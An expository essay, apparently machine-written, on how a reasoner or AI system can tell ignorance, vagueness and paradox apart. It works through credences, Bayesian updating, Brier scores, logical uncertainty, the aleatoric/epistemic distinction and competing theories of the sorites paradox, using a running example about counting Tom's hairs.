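# Telling ignorance, vagueness and paradox apart in reasoning systems

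## Three reasons a question may have no ready answer

Ignorance, vagueness and paradox can each keep a reasoner, human or machine, from answering a question with a plain yes or no. In ignorance, the question has or will have a settled answer, but the reasoner lacks the information to find it. In vagueness, a word in the question neither clearly applies to the case nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant measurements. In paradox, the question's premises refer to themselves or contradict one another, and neither answer is consistent with them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the puzzle of how many grains make a heap is traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived around 400 BCE, and Greek philosophers also discussed sentences that declare themselves false. A person or a language model (a program that learns from text to produce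 text) may reply "I can't say" in all three conditions, but the sensible next step differs in each.

One man can supply most of the examples. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, discusses a case from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer in which someone plucks out Tom Cruise's hairs one at a time. Suppose the plucking stops partway, when Tom no longer clearly has a full head of hair and is not yet clearly bald. An onlooker can see him well but has no means of counting hairs, and faces these questions:

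- Does Tom have fewer than 7,000 hairs on his scalp?
- Is Tom bald?
- Is the sentence "this sentence is false" true?

"I can't say" is a reasonable reply to all three questions, but for different reasons. Tom has a definite number of hairs on his scalp, but the onlooker doesn't know it. The onlooker may have all the relevant facts and still be unable to say whether Tom is bald, since Tom could give an exact count and still be a borderline case. The liar sentence, "This sentence is false," raises a problem of logic rather than observation: if it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* notes that experts have never agreed on a way out, despite 2,300 years of attention.

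### Propositions, truth values and degrees of belief

A proposition is, roughly, what someone believes or doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the sharable objects of such attitudes and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. If the onlooker and Tom's barber both think that Tom has fewer than 7,000 hairs, they believe the same proposition, though each has a separate thought. The same words can also express different propositions. In the encyclopedia's example, Smith in London and Ramirez in Madrid each think "it is raining", but they must believe different propositions because Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong.

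A proposition's truth value is whether it is true or false. If Tom has 6,412 hairs, the proposition that he has fewer than 7,000 has the truth value "true". Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, assumes that true and false are the only truth values and that every sentence has one or the other. *Many-valued logics* (Morgan, 1998) calls this assumption the thesis of bivalence. For example, "Tom had an even number of hairs at noon yesterday" is true or false whether or not anyone ever checks.

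Rumfitt (2018), in *Bivalence and Determinacy*, states the principle of bivalence for statements, meaning declarative utterances or inscriptions that express a complete thought. A speaker can make a statement in this sense without vouching for it, as with the first half of "If Tom is in Germany, he is in Berlin". Tom's baldness and the liar sentence both look like counterexamples to bivalence, but they may be of different kinds. Rumfitt argues that vague statements really are exceptions. He notes that the liar sentence may instead fail to express any thought, in which case it isn't a statement and the principle doesn't cover it.

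A credence is a degree of belief written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that Tom has fewer than 7,000 hairs has a credence of 0.8 in that proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the usual requirements. If exactly one of a set of possibilities must hold, the credences in them may not be negative and must add up to 1. The credence in any proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. So if the credence in "fewer than 7,000" is 0.8, the credence in "7,000 or more" must be 0.2. A contradiction is true in none of the possibilities, so its credence must be 0.

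The same encyclopedia entry describes one way of understanding these numbers, which codes truth as 1 and falsity as 0 and treats a credence as an estimate of the truth value. This works well for claims about hair counts. It is already contentious for "Tom is bald", because if bivalence fails for borderline cases, there may be no truth value to estimate.

Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about seventy of every hundred days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. To score her, someone has to check which days it rained. Someone could score the onlooker's guesses about hair counts in the same way, by counting the hairs, but no such check exists for guesses about whether borderline men are bald.

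### Telling the conditions apart

In ordinary cases, three tests are usually enough to tell ignorance, vagueness and paradox apart. Would more evidence settle the question? Would stipulating a boundary for one of its words settle it? Is either answer consistent with the premises?

| Question | Would more evidence settle it? | Would stipulating a boundary settle it? | Is either answer consistent with the premises? |
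|---|---|---|---|
| Does Tom have fewer than 7,000 hairs? | Yes | No | Yes, both are consistent with what the onlooker knows |
| Is Tom bald? | No | Yes, for the redefined word | Yes, both |
| Is "this sentence is false" true? | No | No | No, neither |

Several of these entries need qualifying.

The evidence test has to allow for evidence that nobody will ever have. No one counted the hairs on Julius Caesar's head and no one can now, but there was a number, so the question is one of ignorance. The same is true of Tom's hair count next New Year's Day, for which the evidence is not available yet. By contrast, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the sentences "Mary has 11 siblings" and "Mary has many siblings". Counting Mary's siblings settles whether the first is true but can leave it unclear whether the second is.

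Wright illustrates the same contrast with a parade of soldiers, each a little shorter than the one before. A spectator grows less and less confident that the man now passing is tall. The spectator could naturally think each man less likely than the last to be over five feet ten. But thinking him less *likely to be tall* sounds like a mistake about the concept, as if his tallness were a further fact that the spectator could see only imperfectly. In a 1902 dictionary definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already attributed the uncertainty to the indeterminate habits of the speaker's language rather than to the interpreter's ignorance.

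Failing to see an answer is weak evidence of vagueness, however. The encyclopedia describes a boy whom people can't classify as obese or not just by looking. His mother can calculate his body mass index and count him as obese if it exceeds 30. If that leaves her unsure, she can consult a weight-for-height chart. If another method could decide the matter, the boy is only a *relative* borderline case, meaning that he is borderline by the methods tried so far. He is an *absolute* borderline case if no possible method would decide it. Only absolute cases contrast with ignorance, and someone who has tried a single method usually can't tell which kind of case it is.

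Stipulation partly settles whether Tom is bald. A clinic could rule that "bald" means having under 10,000 hairs on the scalp. The question then becomes one of counting, and an onlooker who can't count the hairs is ignorant of the answer. The drawback of stipulation is clearer in the encyclopedia's question of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. Anyone can get a "yes" by declaring that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but that answers a new question that only sounds like the old one. This is often good enough for a clinic or a court.

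Answering the hair question requires almost no stipulation. The scalp has no sharp edge near the forehead, so an exact count would require deciding where it ends, but if Tom has around 5,000 hairs, that decision doesn't matter. Stipulation doesn't work for the liar sentence, because if we stipulate that it is false, its description of itself is correct, which makes it true.

The consistency test also detects contradictions that involve no self-reference. Suppose all Tom's brothers are bald, Jim is Tom's brother, and Jim has a full head of hair. These premises imply that Jim is both bald and not bald, so either answer to whether he is bald conflicts with them. This case is easier to resolve than the liar paradox because looking at Jim would help. But it would do so by showing that a premise is false, and the reasoner would then be answering from a different set of premises.

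The conditions can also occur together. Someone who has never seen Tom doesn't know how much hair he has, and might still be unable to say whether he is bald after finding out. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a judgment on "Safia is tall" typically combines uncertainty about Safia's height with uncertainty about where the threshold for "tall" lies.

### Failure modes: being stuck and misreading why

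"Failure mode" has two easily confused senses here. It can mean the condition that blocks an answer, such as the missing count or the contradiction in the premises, which can stop a reasoner who has done everything right. It can also mean a reasoner's avoidable error of mistaking one such condition for another.

Someone who treats vagueness as ignorance looks for more evidence about the borderline case. If a count finds 8,214 hairs on Tom's head and that doesn't show whether he is bald, they order a recount, then a measurement of hairs per square centimetre. Each result gives information about Tom, but none resolves the vagueness of "bald", which is why the question had no ready answer. The French mathematician Émile Borel thought in 1907 that questions about whether "heap" applies were badly put if the questioner insisted on a yes or no.

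The reverse error is to stipulate an answer to a factual question. Imagine a medical trial that admits only people with fewer than 7,000 hairs, and a clerk who, having no count, decides that anyone who looks like Tom "counts as" under the limit. The clerk has guessed at a fact rather than set a convention for using a word, so the trial's records may now be false. A related error is to stop inquiring because a question sounds like a matter of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of where a snake's tail begins. The question can be answered by tracing down from the rib cage, but people ask it as though it had no answer. The encyclopedia also recounts how many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. Wrongly dismissing a question seems worse than measuring pointlessly,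 because pointless measurement wastes effort, whereas a dismissed question can stay unanswered for a long time.

A contradiction should get a credence of 0, even when each of the conflicting claims deserves 0.5. Suppose two notes in Tom's file, made at the same moment, put his hair count at 6,400 and at 7,900. Someone with no reason to prefer either note might fairly give a credence of 0.5 to each being the accurate one, but the probability rules allow only 0 for the proposition that *both* are accurate. On a simple principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to connect belief with action, a person with credence 0.5 in a proposition should be willing to pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true. Someone who gave 0.5 to both notes being accurate should therefore be willing to buy a ticket that can never pay, and would be certain to lose the $50. "Fifty-fifty"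 is also a suspect answer to the liar question, because it treats "true" and "false" as two possible answers when each of them leads to the other.

### Ambiguity is something else

An ambiguous word has several meanings, while a vague word can have a single meaning with an unclear boundary, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the examples of "bat", which is ambiguous and not obviously vague, and "is bald", which looks vague without being ambiguous. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* treats the two as distinct kinds of uncertainty about interpretation. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. "Child" can mean somebody's offspring of any age or a young person, and the second sense has borderline cases.

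A speaker can resolve an ambiguity, but not a borderline case, without changing what the words mean. If someone asks "Did Tom buy a bat?", the listener can ask which kind, and the speaker can say. The speaker can't do the same for a borderline case of "child". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness notes that a speaker can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. The entry also describes a test based on how people react to new information. Someone who asserts that all bachelors are men will still assert it after learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal. Someone who asserts that Martha is a woman will hedge after learning that she is younger than she looks and a borderline case of "woman".

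The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity, on the grounds that a word like "tall" corresponds to many precise interpretations ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm" and so on). It grants that these lie close together, unlike the two meanings of "bat", but closeness does not seem to be the only difference. Both meanings of "bat" are definitely meanings of the word, whereas "taller than 185 cm" is at most an acceptable way of making "tall" precise. A speaker asked whether they had meant 185 or 186 would usually have no answer.

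Philosophers also dispute the division between ignorance, vagueness and paradox. Epistemicists hold that vagueness is a kind of ignorance, because "bald" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) lists Vann McGee among those who think the liar shows that truth is a vague notion. Epistemicism would change the explanation of why the onlooker can't decide whether Tom is bald, but counting his hairs still wouldn't help, since on that view even an exact count would not reveal the boundary.

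## Not knowing a fact

Tom's barber may know that Tom has fewer than 7,000 hairs when an onlooker doesn't. They are looking at the same scalp, so the difference lies in their evidence. Ignorance is therefore a relation between a question that has a definite answer and a reasoner's evidence. The onlooker can stop being ignorant without any change in Tom's hair.

Often the evidence doesn't settle the question and can only move a credence up or down. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move.

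### Updating a credence

Suppose 30% of the barber's customers have fewer than 7,000 hairs. The onlooker knows nothing else relevant, so her credence that Tom has fewer than 7,000 is 0.3. She then scans his scalp with a phone app, which flags it as sparse. The app flags 80% of scalps with fewer than 7,000 hairs and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

Picture 1,000 such customers. The app flags 240 of the 300 who are under the limit and 70 of the 700 who aren't. That makes 310 flagged men, of whom 240 are under the limit, so her new credence should be 240/310, or about 0.77. In symbols, with H for "Tom has fewer than 7,000 hairs" and E for "the app flags Tom":

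P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E) = 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

If the app had not flagged Tom, the same arithmetic would have lowered her probability to 60/690, or about 0.09. If a second app with the same error rates but unrelated errors also flags him, her probability should rise to about 0.96. Running the first app again on the same photograph should not change her probability.

Tom might still have 8,214 hairs. The update would then have moved the onlooker away from the truth, but she would have made no mistake, since 70 of every 310 flagged men are over the limit. So one outcome shows very little about whether a credence was good.

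### Scoring many credences

Suppose several onlookers each state a credence, for each of 20 men, that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. Someone then counts the hairs, and the claim is true of eight of the first ten men and six of the second ten. The Brier score is the average squared difference between credence and outcome, with "true" coded as 1 and "false" as 0. A lower score is better.

| Onlooker | Stated credences | Calibrated? | Brier score |
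|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 for the first ten, 0.6 for the rest | Yes | 0.20 |
| Ben | 0.7 for all twenty | Yes | 0.21 |
| Cal | 0.95 for the first ten, 0.6 for the rest | No, too confident about the first ten | 0.21 |
| Dee | 0.5 for all twenty | No, 70% of the claims were true | 0.25 |

Ana's first ten claims contribute 8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.6 and her second ten contribute 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6² = 2.4, so her score is 4.0 / 20 = 0.20. Ben is just as well calibrated, because 14 of his 20 claims at 70% were true, but he scores slightly worse because he didn't separate the more likely men from the less likely ones. The score also rewards honesty, since someone whose real credence is 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 if she reports 0.8 and 0.20 if she reports 1.

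Calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, is a weaker achievement on its own than it sounds. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) cites a 1998 result by Foster that a forecaster can achieve it even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. Yet neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, are rarely calibrated, according to *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025).

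Manchingal and colleagues also argue that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1/52, but someone handed an unknown deck, which may have missing or duplicate cards, might give the same number for lack of a better one. For the unknown deck, Manchingal and colleagues would prefer to use a set or range of probabilities. The two states also differ in how the reasoner would respond to evidence. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in heads both for a coin known to be fair and for a bent coin of unknown bias. After ten heads in a row, the credence should stay at 0.5 for the fair coin but rise to 11/12 for the bent one, if every bias seemed equally likely at the start. Manchingal and colleagues grant that Bayesian models with probabilities over probabilities can represent this kind of ignorance, but object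 that these models require a great deal of computation.

### The world, the future and what follows from one's premises

Tom's hair count today and Caesar's hair count are facts about the present and the past. Tom's count next year is in the future, and some philosophers deny that statements about the future are already true or false. A forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute, because someone can score the forecast when the time comes.

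A third kind of ignorance can occur even when no observation is missing. Most people can't say at once whether 1,517 is prime, although they accept the rules of arithmetic and those rules determine the answer. (It isn't prime, because it equals 37 × 41.) Philosophers and computer scientists call this *logical uncertainty*. It is hard to reconcile with the rule that contradictions get a credence of 0. "1,517 is prime" contradicts arithmetic, so the rule requires a credence of 0 even from someone who hasn't yet found the factors.

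A reasoner can have all the data and still not know a fact that follows from it, because its computing is limited. *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* describes a network of points and links, given in full, with exactly one largest group in which every point links to every other. The network already determines whether point 17 belongs to the group, so asking for the probability seems senseless, but someone who can't search the whole network may still want a number. *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017) suggests treating such a probability as a kind of approximation algorithm, the best answer a reasoner can reach with limited computing. Logical induction is one method of assigning these numbers, revising them as a program works through more proofs.

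### A hypothesis that was false all along

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a larger-scale example of logical uncertainty. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some way of making variables true or false satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition looks like "A or B or not C". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In *Why You Can Do Better Than “Optimal” On Leetcode & SAT*, Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, tells Peterman about an easy shortcut. Each condition rules out one of the eight settings of its three variables, so a program only has to try the other seven and can then repeat the trick on what remains. This cuts the work to about 1.91ⁿ steps.

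Better shortcuts lower the 1.91 further. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that there is a limit to how far they can lower it: for some fixed c greater than 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Many researchers assumed this was true, but AI systems refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, together with a computer-checked proof, and that Anthropic released a separate paper. The stronger version of the hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about longer conditions, was also refuted.

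Nothing about 3-SAT changed that month. The hypothesis was already false in 1999, but people lacked a derivation. They also couldn't have found the answer by timing this algorithm on a computer. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold.

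The believers may still have been reasonable. A person with a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis takes a Brier penalty of 0.81 on it, but someone who is well calibrated at 90% will be wrong one time in ten. Their evidence was also indirect. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch lists reasons for believing P ≠ NP, a related conjecture that is still open. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. One of his reasons is that many people have looked for such an algorithm without success, which he calls worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". According to Williams, Impagliazzo stresses that he and his colleagues deliberately chose the word "hypothesis" over "conjecture". Williams disbelieved the stronger version before it was refuted, a position Peterman took to be a minority view.

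Experts can disagree about a fixed mathematical fact just as they can about tomorrow's weather. Williams gave P ≠ NP a credence of 80%, arguing that new algorithms surprise researchers all the time but proofs of difficulty rarely do. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), called the remaining 20% "nearly 20% too high" and objected that arguments from past surprises pick out the exceptions. The 2026 refutation was the sort of surprise Williams had in mind, though it doesn't settle P versus NP. His numbers shouldn't be relied on heavily, since a Stack Exchange answer quotes his caution that they are "nothing too rigorous" and that the comparisons between problems matter more. Refusing to give a credence isn't obviously safer. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, warns that agnosticism about open problems can become too much scepticism, because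 it ignores evidence that falls short of proof.

The refutation also reopened some questions. Researchers had shown that if the hypothesis held, various other problems had no fast algorithms. Fortnow points out that those conclusions may still be true. But this argument no longer supports them, so a researcher who accepted them because of it should now be less sure.

### Unprovable is not paradoxical

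Some mathematical questions can't be settled from the axioms in use. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, shows that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic and axioms that a program could list leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Adding such a statement to the theory creates no contradiction, because the theory can't refute it, and adding its denial creates none either, because the theory can't prove the statement. The liar sentence also gets neither "yes" nor "no", but because either answer leads to a contradiction.

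An unprovable statement can still have a definite truth value. For example, a theory may be unable to prove or refute the statement "this program eventually stops". If the program did stop, a record of its run would prove the statement, so the program never stops and the statement is false.

The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is harder to classify. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute it, and philosophers disagree about whether it nonetheless has an answer. If it has no answer, nobody is ignorant of one, but the hypothesis still wouldn't be a paradox.

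### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. More data can reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge, but not *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise. An unknown deck of cards is a standard example of the epistemic kind, and a coin toss of the aleatoric kind. Not knowing how tomorrow's toss will land is still ignorance in the broader sense, because the coin will land one way or the other.

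Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can depend on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, which would turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise acknowledges that measuring extra features can reduce uncertainty that counted as aleatoric without them.

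Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other. Their main example amounts to asking how much epistemic uncertainty there is about the next toss of a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when nothing shows which.

- If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, it is at its maximum, because one predicts heads for certain and the other tails.
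- If it is the number of hypotheses still in play, it is close to zero, because only two remain out of all the possible biases.
- If it is distance from the training data, the answer depends on how much data the model has seen from similar cases.

"Aleatoric" also has conflicting definitions. Suppose a programmer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some error will remain however much data she collects, so it is aleatoric under one definition. But she could remove that error by fitting a curve, so it isn't aleatoric under another.

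ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* also reports an experimental finding by Mucsányi and colleagues. Across twelve methods, the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they put cases in nearly the same order. This is weaker evidence than the coin example, which involves no estimation, because crude estimators could fail to separate two quantities that are distinct.

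Young proves the complaint with an example that works like a machine with two buttons. The left button gives a fresh random 0 or 1 at each press. The right button always gives the same digit, which was chosen in advance by a fair coin flip. A model given only presses of the left button will never learn anything about the right one, however many it gets, but a single press of the right button would reveal its digit. The field's standard measure counts this uncertainty as wholly epistemic, but the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty, "reducible by more training data", excludes it. A defender of the definition can reply that *some* data would reduce it. Young accepts this, but then whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data a reasoner can get. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more of the same data would remove and the kind that only data from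 a different source would remove.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" were not made for vagueness or paradox. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers need many concepts, while the scheme has only two. Suppose ten people label photographs of Tom, six as "bald" and four as "not bald". A standard classifier would treat the split as noise in the labels, and so as aleatoric. But the labellers may all see Tom clearly and disagree only about whether the vague word "bald" applies. Unless epistemicism is right, there is no correct label for them to miss. The liar sentence doesn't even have a consistent answer for the model to predict.

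### Uncertain information and an uncertain attitude

All these definitions don't specify who or what is uncertain. *Can machines be uncertain?* (Rosa, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty in the information a system has from uncertainty as the system's own attitude. Either can occur without the other. Someone may be completely sure that intelligent aliens live on a distant planet when her evidence leaves the question open, and someone with conclusive evidence that he can learn Italian may still be unsure whether he can. Rosa calls uncertainty in the information "epistemic" and uncertainty in the attitude "subjective". This can be confusing because machine-learning researchers use "epistemic" for roughly what Rosa calls "subjective".

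Machines can show the same mismatch. Rosa imagines a neural network that learns from human-labelled examples to sort product reviews into sincere and sarcastic. The labellers disagree about reviews containing "Thanks a lot", but the network may classify such a review as sincere without any sign of uncertainty.

A harder case is a program that stores a probability of 0.96 for "Quentin will make a new movie" but follows a rule to state without qualification any claim with a probability above 0.95. Rosa prefers to deny that the whole system is uncertain, because the stored number never makes it hesitate or hedge. On this view, a probability inside a language model need not be an attitude of the system that uses it. Rosa concedes that critics can then no longer accuse the program of ignoring its own uncertainty. They can still accuse it of being surer than its information warrants, which seems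 to be most of their objection.

Uncertainty doesn't always take the form of a credence. Rosa describes a pupil, Maria, who knows that the solar system has eight planets but has never heard the name of any planet other than Earth. She can wonder which planet is the largest without having a credence in "Jupiter is the largest", because she has no concept of Jupiter. A program can also store a question with no probability attached while holding everything it needs to work out the answer. Rosa calls such a program explicitly uncertain but says it implicitly has the answer. A calculator program that has just received the question "Is 1,517 prime?" would be in that position until it divided by 37.

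## Borderline cases of vague words

If Tom is a borderline case of "bald", no calculation from his hair count will settle whether he is bald, whereas dividing 1,517 by 37 settles whether it is prime. Burnett and Sutton (2020), in *Vagueness and Natural Language Semantics*, describe three marks of a vague word. It has borderline cases, such as Tom. It has no apparent sharp boundary, so nobody can point to a single hair whose loss would make Tom bald. It also gives rise to sorites arguments, which move in small steps from a clear case to an absurd conclusion. "Prime number" applies to infinitely many numbers but has none of these marks, so a word can be general without being vague.

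Some words show the marks of vagueness in one direction only. Burnett and Sutton imagine a carsick passenger who wants to take straight roads. If a road is straight enough for her, then a road with one more millimetre of bend is too, so a sorites argument can be built for "straight". The argument fails for "not straight", because removing the last millimetre of bend from a road leaves a perfectly straight one, which nobody would call "not straight". With "tall", the argument works in both directions, for "tall" and for "not tall".

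Peirce's 1902 definition concerns borderline cases. A proposition is vague, on his account, when some possible situations leave it intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker would have taken the proposition to rule them out, had he thought of them. The uncertainty arises, in Peirce's words, "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". Suppose the barber says that Tom is bald. He has always applied "bald" to hairless men and withheld it from men with thick hair, but nothing in his habits covers a man with 8,214 hairs. A listener who knew everything about how the barber talks still couldn't work out whether his remark allows for that number. (Epistemicists disagree, since they think that usage fixes a boundary nobody can trace.)

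Peirce's definition also explains why unfamiliar cases are so often borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Locke's example of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. People had never needed to decide whether "same person" follows the body or the memories, because a person's memories had always stayed with their body.

### The sorites argument

A sorites argument about baldness has two premises and a conclusion:

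1. A man with no hairs on his scalp is bald.
2. For every number n, if a man with n hairs is bald, then so is a man with n + 1 hairs.
3. Therefore, a man with 100,000 hairs is bald.

The reasoning uses *modus ponens*, the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". A hairless man is bald, so a man with one hair is bald, so a man with two hairs is bald, and after 100,000 uses of the rule, a man with 100,000 hairs is bald. The heap version works downwards. If 100,000 grains make a heap, and taking one grain away always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

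The one-more-hair premise is the obvious one to reject. The logician George Boolos observed that, besides plausible claims about neighbouring numbers, it directly implies that if a hairless man is bald, so is a man with 100,000 hairs. People may overlook this because they hear the premise as a loose generalisation like "people have ten toes", which holds despite a few exceptions. But in classical logic, if the premise is false, then for some number n, a man with n hairs is bald and a man with n + 1 hairs isn't. "Bald" would then have the sharp boundary it seemed to lack.

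Philosophers have tried rejecting almost every part of the argument:

| Position | What its defenders reject | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nihilism | "A man with no hairs is bald" | Strictly speaking, vague words apply to nothing |
| Epistemicism | The one-more-hair premise | It fails at one particular number, which nobody can know |
| Supervaluationism | The one-more-hair premise | It fails on every way of making "bald" precise, but at different numbers |
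| Degree theory | The complete truth of the one-more-hair premise | Each step loses a little truth, and the losses add up |
| Intuitionism | The one-more-hair premise, and the inference from its falsity to a boundary | Showing that a claim can't hold for every number doesn't identify an exception |
| Subvaluationism | *Modus ponens* | "A" and "if A then B" can be true on different ways of making "bald" precise |

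Subvaluationists count a statement as true if it is true on at least one precisification (an admissible way of giving a vague word a sharp boundary). They can reject the one-more-hair premise when it is stated as a single generalisation, because it is false on every precisification. But when the premise is split into 100,000 separate conditionals, each is true on some precisification, so to block the argument they have to deny that *modus ponens* is valid.

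In *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, Tzouvaras (2026) offers a new solution that relies on the fact that people never watch anything without interruption. On this account, an observer never sees Tom change from not bald to bald, because the change always happens when she isn't looking. That may suit someone who watches Tom's hair thin over the years, but it is less clear how it helps with the argument above, which anyone can run from a list of numbers without observing Tom.

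### Truth on every precisification

Supervaluationists set a stricter standard than subvaluationists, counting a statement as true only if it is true on *every* precisification and as false only if it is false on every one. Suppose Tom has 8,214 hairs and there are just three admissible boundaries for "bald": under 6,000 hairs, under 8,000 and under 10,000. (A realistic list would be far longer.)

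| Statement | Under 6,000 | Under 8,000 | Under 10,000 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom is bald | False | False | True | Neither true nor false |
| Tom is not bald | True | True | False | Neither true nor false |
| Tom is bald or not bald | True | True | True | True |
| Tom is bald and not bald | False | False | False | False |

Tom falls on one side or the other of each possible boundary for "bald", so "Tom is bald or not bald" is true on every boundary. Which half is true depends on the boundary, so neither half is true overall. Supervaluationists can therefore keep every logical truth of classical logic while giving up the principle that every statement is true or false.

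Burnett and Sutton cite an example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington that makes it seem less odd that "A or B" can be true when neither "A" nor "B" is. A librarian may have no clear answer to whether a book belongs under philosophy of language or philosophy of logic, but if the library has a joint section for both subjects, the book clearly belongs there.

A sharp boundary for "bald" is admissible only if it makes a hairless man bald and makes anyone with less hair than a bald person bald too. The second condition links different cases, and the logician Kit Fine called such links *penumbral connections*. They make "If Tom is bald, then a man with 8,100 hairs is bald" true, even though both men are borderline cases.

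The main objection to supervaluationism concerns the sorites argument. Each column of the table has a largest number of hairs that counts as bald, either 5,999, 7,999 or 9,999. So the sentence "some number of hairs is the largest that counts as bald" is true on every precisification, and supervaluationists have to assert it, even though they also want to say that "bald" has no sharp boundary.

They can reply that "some number is the last bald one" is true, but people hear it as "some number is definitely the last bald one", which is false because no *particular* number is the last one on every precisification. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, tested a general form of this idea on 350 students in Calgary. Some read about a woman who was between clearly rich and clearly not rich, then classified "Susan is rich" and "Susan is definitely rich" as true, false,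 neither, both and so on. Others did the same with "heavy". Only 39% gave the same answer to both sentences about "rich", and 24% did for "heavy". About 73% of each group called the "definitely" sentence false, but far fewer said this of the plain one.

So people don't generally treat "rich" and "definitely rich" as the same. The reply could still be right about sentences of the form "some number is the last one", which this experiment didn't include. But supervaluationists would then need to explain why people confuse a claim with its "definitely" version there and not in simpler sentences.

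Supervaluationists also can't always suppose A, derive B and conclude "if A then B", which is one of the most familiar steps in a proof. If "Tom is bald" is true on every precisification, then he is definitely bald, so "Tom is definitely bald" follows from "Tom is bald". But if Tom is a borderline case, "If Tom is bald, he is definitely bald" isn't true, because it is false on the precisifications where he is bald.

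### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists replace the two truth values with all the numbers from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). As a man gains hair, "he is bald" becomes gradually less true. The philosopher Nicholas Smith builds this into his definition of vagueness, on which "bald" is vague because whenever two men have very similar hair, the statements that they are bald are very similar in truth (summarised in Williams 2011, *Nicholas JJ Smith*).

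Degree theorists usually work out the values of longer sentences with rules that go back to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz:

- "Not A" has the value 1 minus the value of A.
- "A and B" has the lower of the two values.
- "A or B" has the higher of the two values.
- "If A then B" has the value 1 if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise it has the value 1 minus the drop from A to B.

Suppose "Tom is tall" has the value 0.5. Then "Tom is not tall" has the value 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "Tom is tall and not tall" has the lower of these two values, which is 0.5, and "Tom is tall or not tall" also has the value 0.5. A classical contradiction and a classical logical truth are therefore both half true. When every value is 0 or 1, the rules give the same results as classical logic.

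To apply this to the sorites argument, suppose "he is bald" is completely true up to 5,000 hairs and its degree of truth then falls evenly to 0 at 15,000. Each additional hair in that range lowers its degree of truth by 0.0001. Every conditional of the form "if a man with n hairs is bald, so is a man with n + 1" is then at least 0.9999 true, so people understandably treat it as completely true. But over 10,000 hairs, these small decreases take "he is bald" from completely true to completely false.

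Whether *modus ponens* is at fault in the sorites argument depends on how validity is defined. If a valid argument only has to lead from completely true premises to a completely true conclusion, *modus ponens* is valid, and the sorites argument fails because its one-more-hair premise isn't completely true. If a valid argument's conclusion can never be less true than its least true premise, *modus ponens* is invalid, since premises with truth values of 0.5 and 0.9999 can lead to a conclusion with a value of 0.4999.

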